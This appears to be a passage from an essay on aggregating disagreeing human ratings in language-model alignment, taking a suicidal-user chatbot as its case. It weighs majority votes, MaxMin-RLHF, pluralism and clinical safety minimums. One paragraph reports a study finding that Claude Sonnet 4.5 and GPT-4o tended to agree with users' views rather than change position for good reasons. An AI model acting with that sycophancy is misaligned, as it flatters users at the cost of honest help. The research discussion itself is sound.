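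Asking raters for more information seems more promising than refining the count. With only one comparison per rater, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater can be enough to distinguish these two cases under certain assumptions. In mental health, raters are few and each has already read the reply carefully, so a developer could simply ask them how bad it is.

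### What changed in trained models

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how different ways of handling disagreement affect a model. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate an uncensored model's replies to prompts about gender, some openly hostile to women. About three people rated each of 1,761 replies on five-point scales. The researchers then trained seven small models on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models' toxicity from 0 to 1.

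| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority vote for each reply | −0.158 |
| One rater's score for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Training on every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training on majority votes. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority views. This is probably not the whole explanation, because averaging (second row) also gives each reply a single label and did about as well as keeping every rating.

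A simpler explanation is that majority voting works badly with three raters and five options. If the raters answer 2, 3 and 5, there is no majority. The researchers broke ties at random, so the "majority" label in those cases was one person's rating. That would explain why majority voting did little better than using a single rater. The result in the last row can be explained just as simply by the loss of data, since raters disagreed on 85% of the replies and requiring unanimity threw away most of the training data.

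Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents more people's views. GPT-4o-mini applied a single standard of toxicity throughout, although two human experts agreed with its scores about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 replies. Still, the results give developers a good reason to avoid majority votes on multi-point scales. The way the researchers combined ratings also affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Switching from majority votes to using every rating changed toxicity by 0.084, while models trained on women's and men's ratings differed by 0.035.

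### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built the rule that picks B into the training process. Their method doesn't need to know in advance which group a rater belongs to:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retrain each reward model on its own raters. Repeat until the assignments settle.
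3. Find the group that is currently least satisfied with the AI model's replies and adjust the model to please that group. Repeat this throughout training.

The researchers first showed why a single reward model is a problem. When two groups had equal numbers of raters, the model correctly predicted the second group's preferences 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than chance.

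They then compared trained models with the original model on three datasets. These are the trained models' average win rates, judged by each group's preferences.

| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, equal groups | 55% | 53% |
| Single reward model, first group ten times larger | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin | 57% | 57% |

The first row is the fairer comparison for MaxMin, because its reward models seem to have been trained on equal numbers of raters from each group. There, its advantage for the second group is only about four points, much smaller than its advantage over the ten-to-one model. GPT-4 played the raters and judged the results on just 50 prompts, so chance could explain a gap of that size. The experiment is strong evidence against letting the larger group swamp the smaller one, but weaker evidence for MaxMin as the remedy.

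The rule's result also depends heavily on which groups count. Suppose the developer adds a fourth group that regards any offer of outside help as a betrayal, and this group scores replies A, B and C at 3, 0 and 10. The lowest scores become 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so the rule now picks A, which three of the four groups score at 5 or below. Even a very small group could have this effect, because the rule ignores group size by design. The result also depends on scoring habits, since a group that marks everything harshly will often look like the worst-off even if it is no unhappier than the others.

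A developer could instead keep the groups' reward models separate. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) describes systems that learn a model of each person and let those models vote, but someone must still choose the voting rule. The developer could also train a version of the AI model for each group and match users to versions. For the sleepless user, the developer would have to guess a group from one message, and even age, gender and race together are poor predictors of what someone wants.

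### Several views, one view or a random draw

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a single model to reflect many people's values. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the range of reasonable answers. A *steerable* model adapts its answer to a chosen perspective, such as the user's own. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

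The distributional form is the worst fit for a crisis. If the three groups were equally large and everyone gave their favorite reply, a third of users would get A, two thirds would get C, which clinicians scored 1, and nobody would get B. Someone who wrote twice in one night could also get contradictory advice. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that randomness is undesirable when behavior needs tight control. They recommend the form for other purposes, such as simulating a population's answers to a survey.

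Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the range of reasonable views, suits decisions that a user has time to think about, such as whether to tell an employer about a diagnosis. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to answer this way, so it need not take much compute. But someone who has barely slept for weeks doesn't need a range of opinions on hotlines. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, which here could mean presenting "you're better off telling nobody" as one reasonable view among several. A short list of ways to reach a person would still let the user choose, for example between a text line and a friend, without having to weigh up a debate first.

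Steering is the best fit, provided it has limits. The model could follow a preference about hotline numbers that the user set while calm. The user's refusal during the conversation should also count, since they have given a reason for it. But the model shouldn't adapt to every belief the user holds, such as the belief that everyone would be fine without them. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) note that a model can reflect many views across its users while simply agreeing with each of them. In a small test of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, they found that the models tended to follow the user's view on contested questions and scored low on changing position for good reasons.

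Steering should therefore change how the model offers help, but not whether it asks about danger. Most users won't have set a preference, so the developer also needs a default.

### Dividing authority by question

The developer could give each group the questions it is best placed to answer, rather than choose one group to judge whole replies. Clinicians would decide whether a reply is factually correct and whether it leaves someone in danger. People with lived experience would decide whether it is insulting, stigmatizing or likely to make someone feel dismissed. The public would decide the defaults, such as whether a chatbot offers crisis contacts to users who haven't expressed a preference.

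Some evidence supports dividing authority between the groups, since disabled people recognized ableism more readily than others did and clinicians know more about delayed harm. But no study has tested whether this produces better replies.

The hardest part is deciding who should answer each question. Clinicians may see giving a hotline number as a question of safety, because a user without one could die. A former patient may see it as a question of trust, because repeating the number makes the user feel that nobody was listening. The public may see it as an ordinary default. All three descriptions are accurate, so whoever classifies the question largely decides the answer. Even when everyone agrees that a question is clinical, someone must still choose which clinicians to ask, because psychiatrists apply conflicting standards.

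On questions that overlap, each group could be allowed to reject a reply but not to impose one. If a reply needed a score of at least 5 from every group, people with lived experience would reject A, clinicians would reject C, and B would pass. This often leads to the same choice as protecting the worst-off group. The advantage is that each group only has to say what it can accept, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether a clinician's 6 means the same as a patient's 6.

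Asking raters which replies are acceptable before asking which is best can also change how popular each reply appears. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, the replies to each prompt came from three sets. When the researchers picked a single winner per prompt, the first set won 57 times and the third won 14. But a majority of raters accepted the first set's reply on 79 prompts and the third set's on 73. Ties are common with three raters, so the tie-breaking method may have caused much of the gap in wins.

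If every group has a veto, sometimes no reply will pass. The writers can try again during development, but in a live conversation the model has to say something, so the developer must decide in advance which objections can never be overruled.

### A fixed safety minimum

The strongest reason for a minimum is that some harms can't be undone. A mean lets high ratings from two groups offset the clinicians' rating of 1, even though pleasant conversations can't make up for a death. A minimum rules out C however popular it is, and leaves the choice between A and B to the people who know what it is like to receive them.

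Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, defend a similar structure for AI in general. They want models to be as competent as possible within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's differing values would shape everything else, but popularity could never justify breaking a constraint. A comforting lie would therefore be unacceptable even if it helped the user. When no answer satisfies all the constraints, they would have the model refuse. Refusal works for many requests, but it is a poor fallback for the sleepless user, because refusing to talk to someone in danger is itself a risk. A mental health minimum therefore needs a safe reply that the model can give instead of refusing.

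The exact number in the example matters less than it might seem.

| Lowest clinical score allowed | Replies left | Choice of people with lived experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | C |
| 2 to 7 | A and B | B |
| 8 or 9 | A | A |

Any minimum from 2 to 7 leads to B. With a minimum of 8, the clinicians make the whole decision, although the developer could still announce that people with lived experience made the final choice. The minimum should therefore be low enough to leave people with lived experience a real choice among the answers that meet it.

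The main objection to a minimum is that it only shifts the dispute to who should set it. Kazeev and Phan respond to the charge that their minimum reflects particular cultural values. They call its goals objective because developers can check them against something other than approval, such as clinical outcomes for competence. But they accept that people can legitimately disagree about which outcome to measure. A developer who counts deaths within a month might require every reply to include a crisis contact, while one who measures whether people seek help over the following year might worry more about driving them away, and each could support a different minimum with good data.

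Governments set some minimums too. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Reply B would comply because it offers a text line, which is enough under the law, but the listening reply on its own would not. A similar rule could backfire in countries where attempted suicide is still a crime, because contacting an official service there may carry risks that California's legislators had no reason to consider.

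These disputes make a short list of prohibitions easier to defend than a long list of requirements. Hardly anyone would object to a rule that a chatbot must never encourage suicide or explain how to do it. A rule that it must always give a phone number is much easier to dispute, since it can hurt the person it is meant to protect. Some requirements probably still belong in the minimum. Reply C doesn't explicitly encourage suicide, but it is dangerous because of what it leaves out. Requiring the model to ask about suicide when a user hints at it would exclude C without dictating what kind of help comes next.

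The developer should also avoid basing a minimum on an average score. A reply could average 3 even if a third of the clinicians gave it a 1 because they thought it could kill someone. It would be safer to ask each clinician whether the reply is dangerous, and to investigate if even a few say yes. People with lived experience should be able to trigger the same investigation, because a reply that drives someone away from all help is dangerous too.

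### What developers should disclose

Ali and colleagues call for periodic audits to check which groups dominate the data and how technical choices suppress minority views. Outsiders could do much of this auditing if developers published who the raters were, how their ratings split, and what rule turned those ratings into a decision.

The description of the raters should include how many came from each group and how many ratings each group supplied. In a pooled reward model, a group's influence is roughly proportional to its share of the ratings. If clinicians made 2% of the comparisons, they had roughly 2% of the influence, even if the announcement features them prominently.

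Developers should report splits by group, not just as soft labels, where privacy allows. They should also say whether they took majority votes before training, how they weighted the groups or filled a simulated jury, what minimum they applied, and who set it.

For the three replies, a disclosure might read:

> Twelve clinicians, 20 people who have been suicidal and 200 members of the public scored the replies. We excluded reply C because its average score from clinicians was below 3, the minimum set by our safety lead. The people who have been suicidal then preferred B to A. If we had chosen the reply with the highest overall mean score, we would have selected C. Four clinicians wanted a minimum of 8, which would have led us to select A.

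No company could write this for every reply, but it could publish a few such cases and report how often other rules would have led to a different choice. If the mean, the clinicians and the worst-off rule would all lead to the same choice on 95% of prompts, the choice of rule matters mainly for the other 5%, and critics could focus on those. The company could do this without revealing any secret test prompts. Someone who thinks the chatbot is too cautious could then challenge the minimum, the weights or the choice of raters, and the company would have to defend the decision it had disclosed.
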